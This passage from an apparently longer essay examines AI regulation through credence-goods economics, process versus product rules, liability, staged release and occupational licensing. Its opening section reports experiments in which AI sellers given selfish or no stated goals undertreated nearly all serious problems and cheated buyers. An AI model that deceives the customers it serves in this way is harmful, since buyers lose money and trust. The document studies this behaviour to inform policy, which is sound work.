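Erlei also ran the credence-goods game with AI models as sellers. About 300 people first played as sellers and about 300 as buyers, and they met only once. He then replaced the human sellers with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and told it to maximise the earnings of the person it was playing for. He measured efficiency as a share of the highest possible income and counted what people earned by staying away, so his figures are not comparable with those from 2011. With human sellers, efficiency was 61% with no rule, 65% under verifiability and 84% under liability. With AI sellers, it was 37%, 39% and 84%.

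Both sellers and buyers contributed to the difference. Most human sellers were honest, though roughly 30% tried to cheat at least one customer. The AI model undertreated every serious problem unless liability prevented it. Buyers knew when they were dealing with an AI model and were more wary. With no rule, between 44% and 50% of them went to an AI seller, compared with 66% for human sellers. But they were still not wary enough, since four buyers facing AI sellers earned 3.58 between them and would have earned 6.4 by staying away.

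A guarantee of quality does not by itself protect buyers from high prices. Under liability, AI sellers did not reduce efficiency, but they kept more of the gains. They charged 8, where theory predicts 5, so a group of four sellers earned 12.43 and their four buyers earned 7.61.

One version shows that a signal of honesty can mislead buyers. Erlei gave the model 300 examples of how human buyers had responded to human sellers' prices. Under verifiability, the model then charged 8 and 4, which are equal margins, and attracted as many buyers as human sellers did. The theory assumes that a seller with no reason to cheat will be honest, but the model undertreated every serious problem, although it gained nothing by doing so.

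Telling buyers about the seller's goal worked much better than showing them the treatment. In another experiment, human sellers could delegate their decisions to the AI model and choose its goal, for example to maximise their own earnings or the joint earnings of seller and buyer, and most did. With no other rule, efficiency was 74% when buyers could see the goal the seller had chosen and 52% when they could not. When the goals were visible, the share of buyers who picked an AI seller set to maximise the human seller's earnings fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one set to maximise joint earnings rose from 20% to 58%.

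This is encouraging for rules that make AI companies disclose what they have told their models to do. But buyers in the experiment could trust the disclosure because Erlei made sure it was true. He notes that real disclosures may need some regulation to be more than "cheap talk". Someone would have to check them, because a company could publish one set of instructions and use another, or its model might not follow them.

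Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for both sellers and buyers. In 600 one-round markets, every buyer traded under liability. With no rule, trade collapsed unless the sellers had instructions to maximise joint earnings. In 16-round markets with selfish sellers and no rule, prices fell quickly and almost all buyers were trading from the fourth round on, but the sellers still undertreated nearly every serious problem. The AI buyers focused on low prices and ignored what the margins implied about the sellers' incentives.

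Being able to recognise sellers did not consistently help these AI buyers. When sellers had selfish instructions, it reduced four buyers' total earnings over 16 rounds from 160 to 55, below the 102 they would have made by staying away. When sellers had no stated goal, it raised those earnings from 103 to 184. Verifiability did not reliably improve efficiency either. When sellers had no stated goal and buyers could not recognise them, efficiency was 47% without verifiability and 9% with it. Erlei and Meub contrast this with human markets, where they say verifiability consistently improves efficiency. In the 2011 experiment, it did so only in the versions with competition, which are the ones they compare.

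The sellers' instructions mattered far more than recognition or verifiability. Over 16 rounds, sellers told to be selfish or given no goal undertreated 87% to 100% of serious problems, while those told to be fair or to maximise joint earnings undertreated at most 13%. The generous sellers were not a realistic business model, though, because with no rule, those told to maximise joint earnings set prices so low that they lost money.

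Both models are now outdated, and a model playing a simple game may behave differently from one that gives real advice. The experiments concern a model that sells on somebody's behalf, so they are better evidence about companies that use AI as an adviser or salesperson than about how carefully developers build it. Still, they suggest that buyers cannot count on an AI seller for the honesty that keeps some human markets working, and that its instructions are worth inspecting.

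### When AI providers compete

Other economists have modelled the developers themselves. In *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) consider two AI providers that each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality model. Users can see the price, interface and speed, but often cannot tell how reliable the answers are. The better model makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to provide. Its provider can pay for a truthful certificate of quality, which only some users understand.

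The result can be what the preprint calls a quality trap. Suppose, with numbers that are not from the preprint, that 100 users would each gain 3 from the better model, which costs 1 more per user to provide, and that a certificate costs 50. If everyone understood the certificate, the provider could charge each user up to 3 more and make up to 150 in extra profit. If only 20 users understand it, the provider makes at most 40 extra from them, which is not enough to pay for the certificate. Both providers then offer the worse model, although one high-quality provider would make people better off overall.

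*AI as a Credence Good* compares three ways out of a quality trap. Standardised certificates help by increasing the number of users who understand and reward quality. A minimum standard works directly but is blunt. Liability makes low quality more expensive for the provider, which makes the trap less likely, or at least no more likely. The analysis assumes that certificates are true, so certification looks better than it would with careless or dishonest certifiers. The analysis is also purely theoretical, so it can show that a quality trap is possible but not whether today's AI market is in one.

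Competition may also lead developers to release their models too early or too late, depending on the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release a risky system too early, and that this becomes more likely the more similar their technologies are. But firms may also wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's mistakes.

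If a government chooses liability, it has to decide who should pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an architect or doctor who uses AI for a decision that could harm other people. With some probability the AI system is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, giving a plausible answer that has no sound basis and is right only half the time. A system that is reliable 80% of the time therefore gives the right answer 90% of the time. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but users cannot see how much. Users can pay to double-check an answer, but they catch only some hallucinations.

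If users are liable, they have reason to check answers and avoid risky decisions, but the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, she invests more, but users have less reason to check. In this model, users should be liable only when their checking is essential, and the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough without it. During the transition, a somewhat better system can lead users to stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

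## When does regulating process work better than regulating product?

Fines and lawsuits for bad results only work if somebody can observe the results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) starts from this problem and sorts rules by whether they apply to a firm's planning, actions or output. It assumes that a firm can usually work out more cheaply than the government how to reduce the harm it causes, but has too little reason to do so or to share what it knows. If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, any kind of rule would work, because the government could write a perfect list of methods or set exactly the right limit on harm. Since they do cost money, the best kind of rule depends on which of them the government can do cheaply.

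Product regulation requires the government to measure the output, or something that closely tracks it, at a reasonable cost. For example, an official can estimate a factory's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector in the chimney. Safety can be harder to measure. Meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive, and an unsafe chemical plant may go decades without an accident.

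Technology-based regulation works only if most firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly. Otherwise, the prescribed method will be wrong for many firms and soon out of date for the rest. Even a narrow industry can be too varied. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote rules for fruit juice, it noted that no two processors used the same ingredients, technique or building.

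The two conditions give four cases:

| | Firms alike and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Output cheap to measure** | Product or technology-based rules can work; product rules usually cost less | Product rules |
| **Output costly to measure** | Technology-based rules | Management-based rules are the candidate |

In the last case, firms know much more than the government, so there is more to gain from making them do their own analysis. Coglianese and Lazer call these gains only potential. The obstacles that prevent a government from measuring results or prescribing methods may also prevent it from recognising good management.

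A regulator can also split a problem into parts and use a different kind of rule for each. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, requires meat plants to plan for hazards and sets limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

### Do AI developers fit the last case?

Some features of AI output, such as the error rate in news answers, are easy enough to measure for a product rule to work. Very rare failures, and a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being tested, are too hard to measure for such a rule.

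Frontier developers are probably more alike than juice processors, since they all train large neural networks on huge amounts of data. But their technology is not stable. A 2024 law that made every developer test its models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would have been out of date by 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it. Technology-based rules could cover safeguards that will probably change more slowly, such as limits on which employees can copy a model.

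Frontier AI also has very few firms, unlike food and chemicals. The main US workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. The FDA, which is short of staff, reviews fish processors' plans only during inspections, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approves them in advance. A regulator overseeing only a handful of AI developers could read every plan before the developer acted on it. It would still need staff who could tell a good plan from a bad one, and they may be hard to hire.

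### Making firms plan and follow the plan

A management-based rule can require a firm to write a plan, to carry it out, or both. To compare these options, Coglianese and Lazer use a model with two stages. In the first stage, the firm decides whether to study its risks and write a plan, which costs *Cp*. If it doesn't, it faces an expected penalty *P1*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the second stage, a firm with a plan learns *M*, the amount it would gain or lose by carrying the plan out. If it doesn't carry the plan out, it faces an expected penalty *P2*. The firm doesn't know *M* when it decides whether to plan, so it relies on *E(M)*, the payoff it expects from the second stage.

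The firm will therefore plan if *E(M)* − *Cp* is greater than −*P1*, and will carry out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P2*. Without penalties, both comparisons are with zero, which gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | *E(M)* − *Cp* | *M* | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Positive | Nothing |
| B | Negative | Positive | Planning |
| C | Positive | Negative | Carrying out the plan |
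| D | Negative | Negative | Both |

In scenario A, a firm plans and acts out of self-interest. This is the theory behind voluntary programmes such as the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, under which many firms have looked for waste in their own factories.

In scenario B, a firm doesn't plan because it expects too little benefit, but it would find changes worth making if it did. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on firms being in this position. It requires them to look for ways to use less of the chemicals but doesn't require them to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

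Scenario C is harder than it looks because a penalty for not following a plan also discourages planning. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change that would earn the firm $1 million. *E(M)* is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. *E(M)* falls to −$100,000, so the firm does not plan and never finds the profitable change either. If planning costs $50,000, the regulator needs an expected penalty *P1* of more than $150,000 to get the firm to plan.

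Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. A food company, for example, has some incentive to avoid making its customers sick, but illnesses are hard to trace to one plant, so the company will plan too little and carry out too little of its plan.

Which scenario an AI developer is in depends on the risk. It has commercial reasons to look for errors that make customers leave, so those errors fall under scenario A or B, although users miss many errors. Harm to people who are not its customers probably falls under scenario D. If a law requires a developer to delay any model it finds dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look very hard. It could skip a test or choose one unlikely to find anything. The law therefore also needs to require developers to search for dangers, and somebody has to check the search.

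That check is difficult because the firm's expertise, the reason for using management-based regulation, also helps it hide information. A firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never have spotted, especially if the hazard is expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer suggest penalties for falsifying data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some data. The regulator also needs the technical skill to judge whether a plan follows from the data.

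How specifically the duty is worded also matters. The Massachusetts regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents list eight topics that a firm's operating procedures must cover, from the first start-up to equipment inspections. An inspector will struggle to enforce a vague duty consistently, but a very detailed one removes the flexibility that made planning rules attractive. Some regulators put the detail in non-binding guidance, though firms may treat it as binding.

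### A constructed example

A process rule can give a firm a stronger reason to be careful than a product rule does. Suppose that taking care costs a firm $10 million and cuts the chance of a harmful product from 5% to 1%. Checks on the output catch half of all harmful products, and the fine is $100 million.

Under the product rule, care reduces the expected fine by

0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = $2 million.

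Skipping care saves the firm $8 million. Even if checks caught every harmful product, care would reduce the expected fine by only $4 million, so the firm would still save money by skipping it. If checks caught half of the harmful products, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make care the cheaper option.

Now suppose the government instead sends auditors, who detect missing care 30% of the time and impose the same fine. A firm that skips care can expect to pay $30 million, so taking care is cheaper. But the firm could also choose symbolic compliance, which means keeping the documents and offices that a rule requires without changing the work. For example, it could produce impressive documents and set up a safety office that has no influence. If this costs $1 million and auditors detect it 5% of the time, the firm pays 1 + 0.05 × 100 = $6 million on average, which is $4 million less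 than real care costs.

The table gives the firm's expected cost, in millions of dollars, for each choice.

| The firm's choice | Product rule | Process rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real care | 10.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| No care, no show | 2.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| A show of care | 3.5 | 6 | 8.5 |

The firm fakes care even when it faces both rules. Under the process rule alone, auditors would have to expose the fakery more than 9% of the time to make real care the cheapest choice. Checking the output as well would lower that threshold to 7%.

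To state this generally, let *c* be the cost of care, Δ the reduction in the chance of a harmful product, *d* the chance that a check catches a harmful product, and *F* the fine. A product rule makes the firm take care if

Δ × *d* × *F* > *c*.

For the process rule, let *a* be the chance that an audit detects openly missing care, *s* the cost of a show, and *e* the chance that an auditor exposes it. The firm takes care if both

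*a* × *F* > *c* and *s* + *e* × *F* > *c*.

The process rule therefore gives the stronger incentive whenever the smaller of *a* × *F* and *s* + *e* × *F* is greater than Δ × *d* × *F*. In the example, the process rule gives an incentive of $6 million and the product rule $2 million, so neither is enough to induce care that costs $10 million. If care cost $5 million, only the process rule would induce it.

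The fine may also differ between the rules. A court might accept a $100 million fine for a harmful product but only $20 million for a neglected procedure that hurt nobody. The expected fine from the audit would then be only 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million, and the firm would not even need to fake compliance.

The conditions for the process rule do not include Δ, the amount by which care reduces the chance of harm, and this is both the rule's main advantage and its main danger. Suppose care cuts the chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Even with certain detection and a $1 billion fine, a product rule gives the firm a reason to spend at most $1 million on care, while the process rule gives it the same incentive as before. But the process rule also gives that incentive when the required care does nothing, in which case the firm wastes $10 million and the public is no safer. In the original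 example, where Δ is 0.04, spending $10 million on care is worthwhile for society only if a harmful product does more than $250 million of damage, since 0.04 × 250 = 10.

The case for process rules in AI is strongest for rare, severe harms, but these are also the harms with the least evidence about which precautions work. Although a regulator can count how often a filter stops a common kind of misuse, it has no way to count the disasters that a precaution prevented.

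How easily a developer could fake care depends on what the auditor sees. A summary of safety tests looks much the same whether or not anyone at the company acted on the results. An auditor who can rerun the tests and read internal discussions of the failures is more likely to notice faked care, which raises *e*. The developer would also have to invent more material, which raises *s*.

### Effort moves to what somebody measures

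Care consists of many tasks, though the example treats it as a single choice. A rule that rewards one task can draw effort away from the others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. One teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

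In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays a bonus for performance that she can measure. Suppose there are two tasks and she can measure only the first. If she measures it accurately, or if the employee does not mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of effort on the first task is

*B1* − *B2* × (*C12* / *C22*).

Here *B1* and *B2* are what a little more effort on the first and second tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. The ratio *C12*/*C22*, which comes from the employee's costs, is how much effort he takes away from the second task for each unit he adds to the first. If *B1* is 10, *B2* is 8 and the ratio is one half, the best bonus is 6, although the measured work is worth 10. If *B2* is 20 instead, the best bonus is zero. When the tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus than she would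 otherwise.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use a version of this model to explain why few homeowners pay their builder extra for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. A bonus for speed would take the builder's attention away from details that the homeowner can't measure. If those details are essential and compete directly with speed for his time, the best contract has no bonus. This result assumes that people do some work without any incentive, as many builders and teachers do.

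A fine for failing a test works much like a bonus for passing it. Suppose a regulator fined developers whenever their models answered questions from a fixed list about making weapons. Developers would make sure their models refused those questions and might spend less time on dangers not on the list. A larger fine would make this worse. The damage would be smaller if training models to refuse the listed questions also taught them to refuse similar ones.

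This is a reason to be careful with product rules that cover only a few measurable results, but it applies to process rules too. If inspectors count risk assessments, developers will produce more of them, and the best engineers may have to write them instead of looking for faults.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe one remedy that does not require better measurement, which is for an employer to restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the one she wants. They argue that a company should limit private business during working hours more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed salary than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already keeps the salesperson's attention on the job. Similarly, a regulator could set a minimum period between the end of a model's training and its release. Developers would then gain less by rushing their safety work, though they could still waste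 the time.

The other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could have one team make sure a model passes the required tests and a separate team look for failures that no test covers. The second team would not lose time to the first team's deadlines unless managers moved its staff. The theory is about employers, who can set pay and assign work directly, whereas a regulator can only influence these choices.

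### When neither the work nor the result is readable

Managers also choose between watching the work and measuring the results. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that the two methods were not substitutes. Managers seemed to watch behaviour when they knew which actions led to the desired result and could give instructions, and to measure output when they needed to show evidence of performance. Regulators also have to justify themselves to others, so they may prefer a rule that produces numbers even when those numbers don't measure the main danger.

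*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had only 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. The purchasing agents could ask several manufacturers for a price and rely mostly on competition between them. The warehouse had no prices for its many small tasks, so foremen had to walk around, watch people and enforce written rules.

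Ouchi calls these two mechanisms markets and bureaucracies. In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980), he explains that markets are efficient when performance is easy to judge, even if the two sides have very different goals. A standard machine part is easy for a buyer to judge, but an unfamiliar AI service may not be.

Ouchi describes a third mechanism, the clan, for work that neither prices nor supervisors can control well. Members of a clan do the right thing because they share the organisation's values. Hospitals use a similar mechanism. Doctors and nurses do ambiguous work in teams, so assessing what each contributed to a patient's recovery is nearly impossible. Medicine therefore relies on long training that teaches values as well as skills, followed by certification that covers both.

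This suggests that when a regulator can judge neither an AI developer's work nor its results, it should pay attention to who does the work. But AI developers' staff don't go through anything like medical training, and the values they share are not always the public's. Ouchi's example of commitment is a warehouse foreman who believes in the company's objectives. The foreman's commitment helps his manager, but an AI engineer with the same loyalty might help the company hide a problem from the regulator.

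### Waiting for harm and then suing

A government could also leave the choice of precautions to developers and make them pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell examined when this works better than a safety rule set in advance. Liability has an advantage when the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator, because the firm chooses its own precautions. Lawsuits also happen only after harm, while the government has to pay to enforce a safety rule even when nothing goes wrong. Liability works badly when the firm could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

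In the earlier example, suppose a harmful product does $1 billion of damage. If the firm always has to pay in full, care reduces its expected bill by 0.04 × $1 billion = $40 million, so it spends the $10 million on care. The regulator does not need to know what care involves. But if the whole firm is worth only $200 million, care saves it just $8 million, so it skips care. The same happens if the firm can pay in full but victims win compensation in only one case in five. If both problems occur, care saves it $1.6 million.

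The conditions for liability hold for some AI harms. If a chatbot gives a company wrong tax advice, the company can show what the chatbot wrote and how much the mistake cost, and a large developer can pay. Liability is harder to establish when someone uses an AI model to help attack a hospital's computers. The hospital may never learn which model the attackers used, and they might have succeeded without it. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any developer could pay.

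Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) discuss these problems in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. When they assume a developer can pay no more than its revenue, charging it for actual harm no longer gives it the right incentives. They also note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, which makes insurance less likely to cover harm above that limit.

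Their main objection to liability would apply even if every victim sued and every developer could pay. Developers act on the harm they expect, and optimistic developers expect too little. Shavell's point about knowledge therefore needs a qualification. Developers know their systems best, but both they and the regulator may be guessing about some risks.

### Trying a model on a few users first

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a trial in which the regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system to everyone or only to a limited number of users. The regulator then reviews the results and either approves a wider release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

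In their model, each additional user gets some benefit from the system but also imposes a small expected harm on everyone else. Let *u* be the benefit to a user, after subtracting any harm to that user, *h* the harm that each additional user causes to each other person, and *N* the number of people. Ignoring the developer's own share of the harm, immediate release is worthwhile only if

*u* > *N* × *h*.

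If *u* is $50, *h* is a hundredth of a cent and *N* is a million, each user costs the public $100 and gains $50. The developer can charge the user up to $50, so without regulation it will sell to everyone.

Another constructed example shows why making the developer pay for harm may not be enough. Suppose full release would bring $100 million of benefits in each of two years, all of which the developer can collect through its prices. The system does either no harm or $300 million of harm a year. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, but the developer thinks the chance of harm is only one in six. Any release in the first year, even to 1% of users, reveals whether the system is harmful.

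The regulator compares three options:

- Full release has an expected value of 100 − 150 = −$50 million in the first year. In the second year, the system stays on the market only if it is harmless, which is worth $50 million on average. The total is zero.
- A trial with 1% of users loses $0.5 million on average in the first year and gives the same $50 million in the second, for a total of $49.5 million.
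- No release is worth zero.

The trial is clearly the best option. But a developer that has to pay for all harm expects to earn $100 million − $50 million = $50 million from full release in the first year, and only $0.5 million from the trial. It expects the second year to be the same either way, so it releases the system to everyone. Liability for all harm doesn't deter the developer because it doesn't believe it will have to pay in full.

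The regulator could try to correct for this with a tax set in advance, but the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is. A developer would pay less if it seemed pessimistic, so an optimistic developer would have a reason to hide its optimism. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can set it without knowing what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that, in their model, the limit does better than any tax that charges the same amount for each user. A tax that confiscated all revenue from developers who exceeded the limit would work equally well, but it would be nearly the same as the limit.

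Staged release combines process and product regulation. It requires a step in the developer's process, but the final decision depends on the product's measured results. It is therefore an alternative to management-based rules mainly where a trial can measure output that could not be measured before. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced trials for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

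A weakness of the proposal is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, which favors giving the regulator the final say. If the developer in the example is right that the chance of harm is one in six, the trial gives up $49.5 million of expected benefits in the first year. The argument for staged release is much stronger if regulators' beliefs about AI risks are at least as accurate as developers', which is an untested assumption of the model.

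A trial may also fail to reveal the danger. The model allows for trials that produce no information, and for some uncertainty after a trial, but it assumes that a large enough trial is informative. If a system causes serious harm once in a million uses, a trial with 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of showing it. A trial with carefully chosen customers would reveal little about what criminals would do with the system. A trial would also miss harms that take years to appear, such as the effects of bad pension advice. Staged release is therefore most useful for harms that are fairly common and appear quickly, and it leaves much of the problem of rare disasters unsolved.

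Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example. In their model, a developer that bears some of the harm itself may choose to test first, but it will do so less often than the regulator would like, and with too many users.

The approach also depends on being able to withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, the regulator in the model should allow or forbid it based on its current expectations, and in the example it would forbid it. Developers that publish an AI system's weights, the numbers needed to run it, face this problem because they cannot get the copies back. They could still offer the system through their own servers first, where they can switch it off, and publish the weights only if the trial goes well.

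## Does licensing producers raise quality?

Licensing controls who may sell a service and often sets rules for how licence holders work. About one in five employed American adults holds an occupational licence, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). Physicians, lawyers, barbers and truck drivers need one throughout the country.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic case for licensing in a 1963 article on medical care. Patients cannot try a treatment before they buy it, recovery is unpredictable, and the doctor knows far more than they do. Arrow saw licences and medical school standards as ways to reduce patients' uncertainty about their doctor's quality, though he recognised that they also restrict the supply of care.

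A year earlier, Milton Friedman had attacked licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He observed that people in the occupation usually ask for it and their customers rarely do. Practitioners then tend to control the licensing board, which lets them keep out competitors and raise prices. Friedman preferred certification, which would leave patients free to choose someone without a certificate. He accepted that harm to third parties was a better argument for licensing, since an incompetent doctor could start an epidemic.

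### Who gains from a minimum standard?

Hayne Leland's 1979 model applies Akerlof's argument about used cars to professional services. In the used-car example, buyers would pay at most 75, so the owners of sound cars, who wanted 80, kept them. If a law bars poor cars from the market, buyers can safely pay more than 80 and the sound cars sell. Each sale makes the buyer and owner better off by a combined 20. But the law also stops sales of poor cars, each of which was worth 20 more to a buyer than to its owner. With equal numbers of sound and poor cars, the gains and losses cancel out. If a sound car were worth 105 to a buyer, sound cars would still go unsold without the law, and the law would produce gains of 25 for every 20 lost.

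Leland found that a minimum standard is more likely to help when buyers are very sensitive to quality and place little value on poor service. He also found that a profession may set its own standard too high or too low, and thought too high was more likely.

In Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, practitioners can improve their work by investing in training, and clients differ in how much they care about quality. An invented example illustrates the main result. Work costs 60 to supply if the practitioner has trained and 20 if not. A demanding client values a trained practitioner's work at 100 and an untrained practitioner's at 40, while a thrifty client values them at 50 and 35. Clients cannot tell who has trained, so without any rule nobody trains, and competition brings the price down to 20. The table shows each person's gain from one sale, assuming one client of each kind.

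| Rule | Demanding client | Thrifty client | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Licence that requires training | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The same licence, with little competition and a price of 85 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Certification that every client understands | 40 | 15 | 0 |

The licence helps the demanding client, but the thrifty client will not pay 60 for something he values at 50, so he goes without. The total gain rises from 35 to 40, but with two thrifty clients for every demanding one, it would fall from 50 to 40. If practitioners also use the licence to limit competition, as Friedman feared, both clients are worse off than with no rule, even though the work is better. Evidence that licensing raises quality is therefore not enough to show that it helps clients.

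Certification works best in this example because it lets each client choose. This result depends on clients understanding the certificate and on no one else being harmed when the thrifty client hires an untrained practitioner.

### Midwives

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives. In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so a mother's death was much easier to connect to one person's work than it would be in a modern hospital. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns introduced licences for midwives, who had previously faced almost no regulation.

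The researchers compared changes in maternal deaths between states that introduced licences for midwives and states that did not. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 43 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If all of the improvement came from those births, the maternal death rate among them fell by roughly 18%.

The fall in maternal deaths in states that licensed midwives seems to be due to licensing rather than to other improvements in hygiene at the same time. Maternal deaths did not start to fall before the laws took effect. If doctors and hospitals had simply become cleaner, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen afterwards, but they did not fall significantly.

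Some of the requirements were modest. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. In the eight states where basic instruction from a nurse or health officer was enough, maternal deaths still fell by about 5%. The estimated fall was larger in states that required a diploma from a midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance.

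Doctors led the campaign for midwife licensing laws, and many wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies from the time found that more mothers died under the care of doctors than of trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients. Friedman's suspicion about the motives behind licensing seems justified here, but the laws still saved lives.

Licensing can also give people more choice of provider. Kiser (2024) examined American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. She found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave more women access to a midwife, whereas the early laws excluded untrained midwives from an open market.

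### Teachers

Stricter requirements can drive away good candidates as well as bad ones. A physics graduate with other job offers may decide that an extra year of courses to become a teacher isn't worth it. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, looked for effects at both ends of the range of teacher quality. They combined data on 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007 with a survey of 26,280 teachers. During this period, states disagreed about how to get better teachers, so some tightened their rules while others relaxed them. Michigan and Arizona did both at different times, according to SIEPR's *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*.

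When a state's teacher licensing rules became stricter by one standard deviation, the quality of its secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations at the 10th percentile. Average quality and quality at the 90th percentile did not change significantly, and neither did the quality of elementary school teachers. Requirements to take academic courses, such as mathematics and science, accounted for the effect. Requirements for tests, teaching courses and background checks had no robust effect.

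The study measures teacher quality by how selective a teacher's college was, based on the admission test scores of its students. This measures who becomes a teacher, but earlier studies disagree about whether academically stronger teachers get better results from their pupils. The study therefore supports the idea that licensing can exclude the weakest candidates, but it does not show that children learned more.

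### Home repairs

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied more than a million requests on a website where people hire professionals for jobs such as painting or renovation. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the website displayed a badge after checking the document, typically about six days later. The badge did not significantly change a professional's chances of getting hired, but a first customer review raised them immediately.

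In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% put a licence among their top three reasons for choosing a professional. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had one, and most of those found out when they signed the contract. Customers may assume that every professional has a licence. Farronato and colleagues (2024) also report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

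In states and occupations with stricter licensing laws, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave similar ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. There was no sign that stricter laws improved everyone's work, which they could have done even though customers ignored the badge.

These ratings reflect only what customers notice. A homeowner can see whether an electrician arrived on time and whether the lights work, but not whether the wiring could start a fire in ten years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss hidden dangers, harm to other people and rare but serious mistakes. The study is good evidence that stricter licensing does little for the qualities customers experience, but much weaker evidence about its effect on credence qualities.

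Some evidence on hidden qualities also counts against licensing. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits' teeth. Recruits who grew up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than the others, although strict rules seemed to raise the price of basic dental work.

### What licensing costs

Kleiner and Soltas estimated the overall effect of licensing by comparing employment and pay in occupations that some states license and others do not. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. They allowed for general differences between states and between occupations. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and reduced employment in it by 29%.

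"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that licensing destroys about 12% of the total value that workers and consumers get from an occupation. Workers bear about 70% of this loss because higher pay covers only 60% of the cost of the required training. Consumers bear the rest because, for every $10 that licensing adds to the price of a job, they value the work only about $8 more.

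Workers who already have jobs often support licensing, which makes sense if the law exempts them from the new training. They then get higher wages while newcomers pay for the training.

Kleiner and Soltas infer the benefit of licensing from what consumers will pay, assuming that consumers value training correctly and that nobody else is affected. These assumptions are a serious limitation for credence goods. If homeowners underestimate the danger of bad wiring, or a fire spreads to the house next door, the estimate understates the value of licensing. The study's main results also provide little evidence about doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them. Extrapolating from the occupations they could study, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing raises what consumers would pay by 50% in universally licensed occupations, enough to make it worthwhile. The extrapolation is large,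 but it is still a reason not to apply the 12% loss to medicine.

### When does it help?

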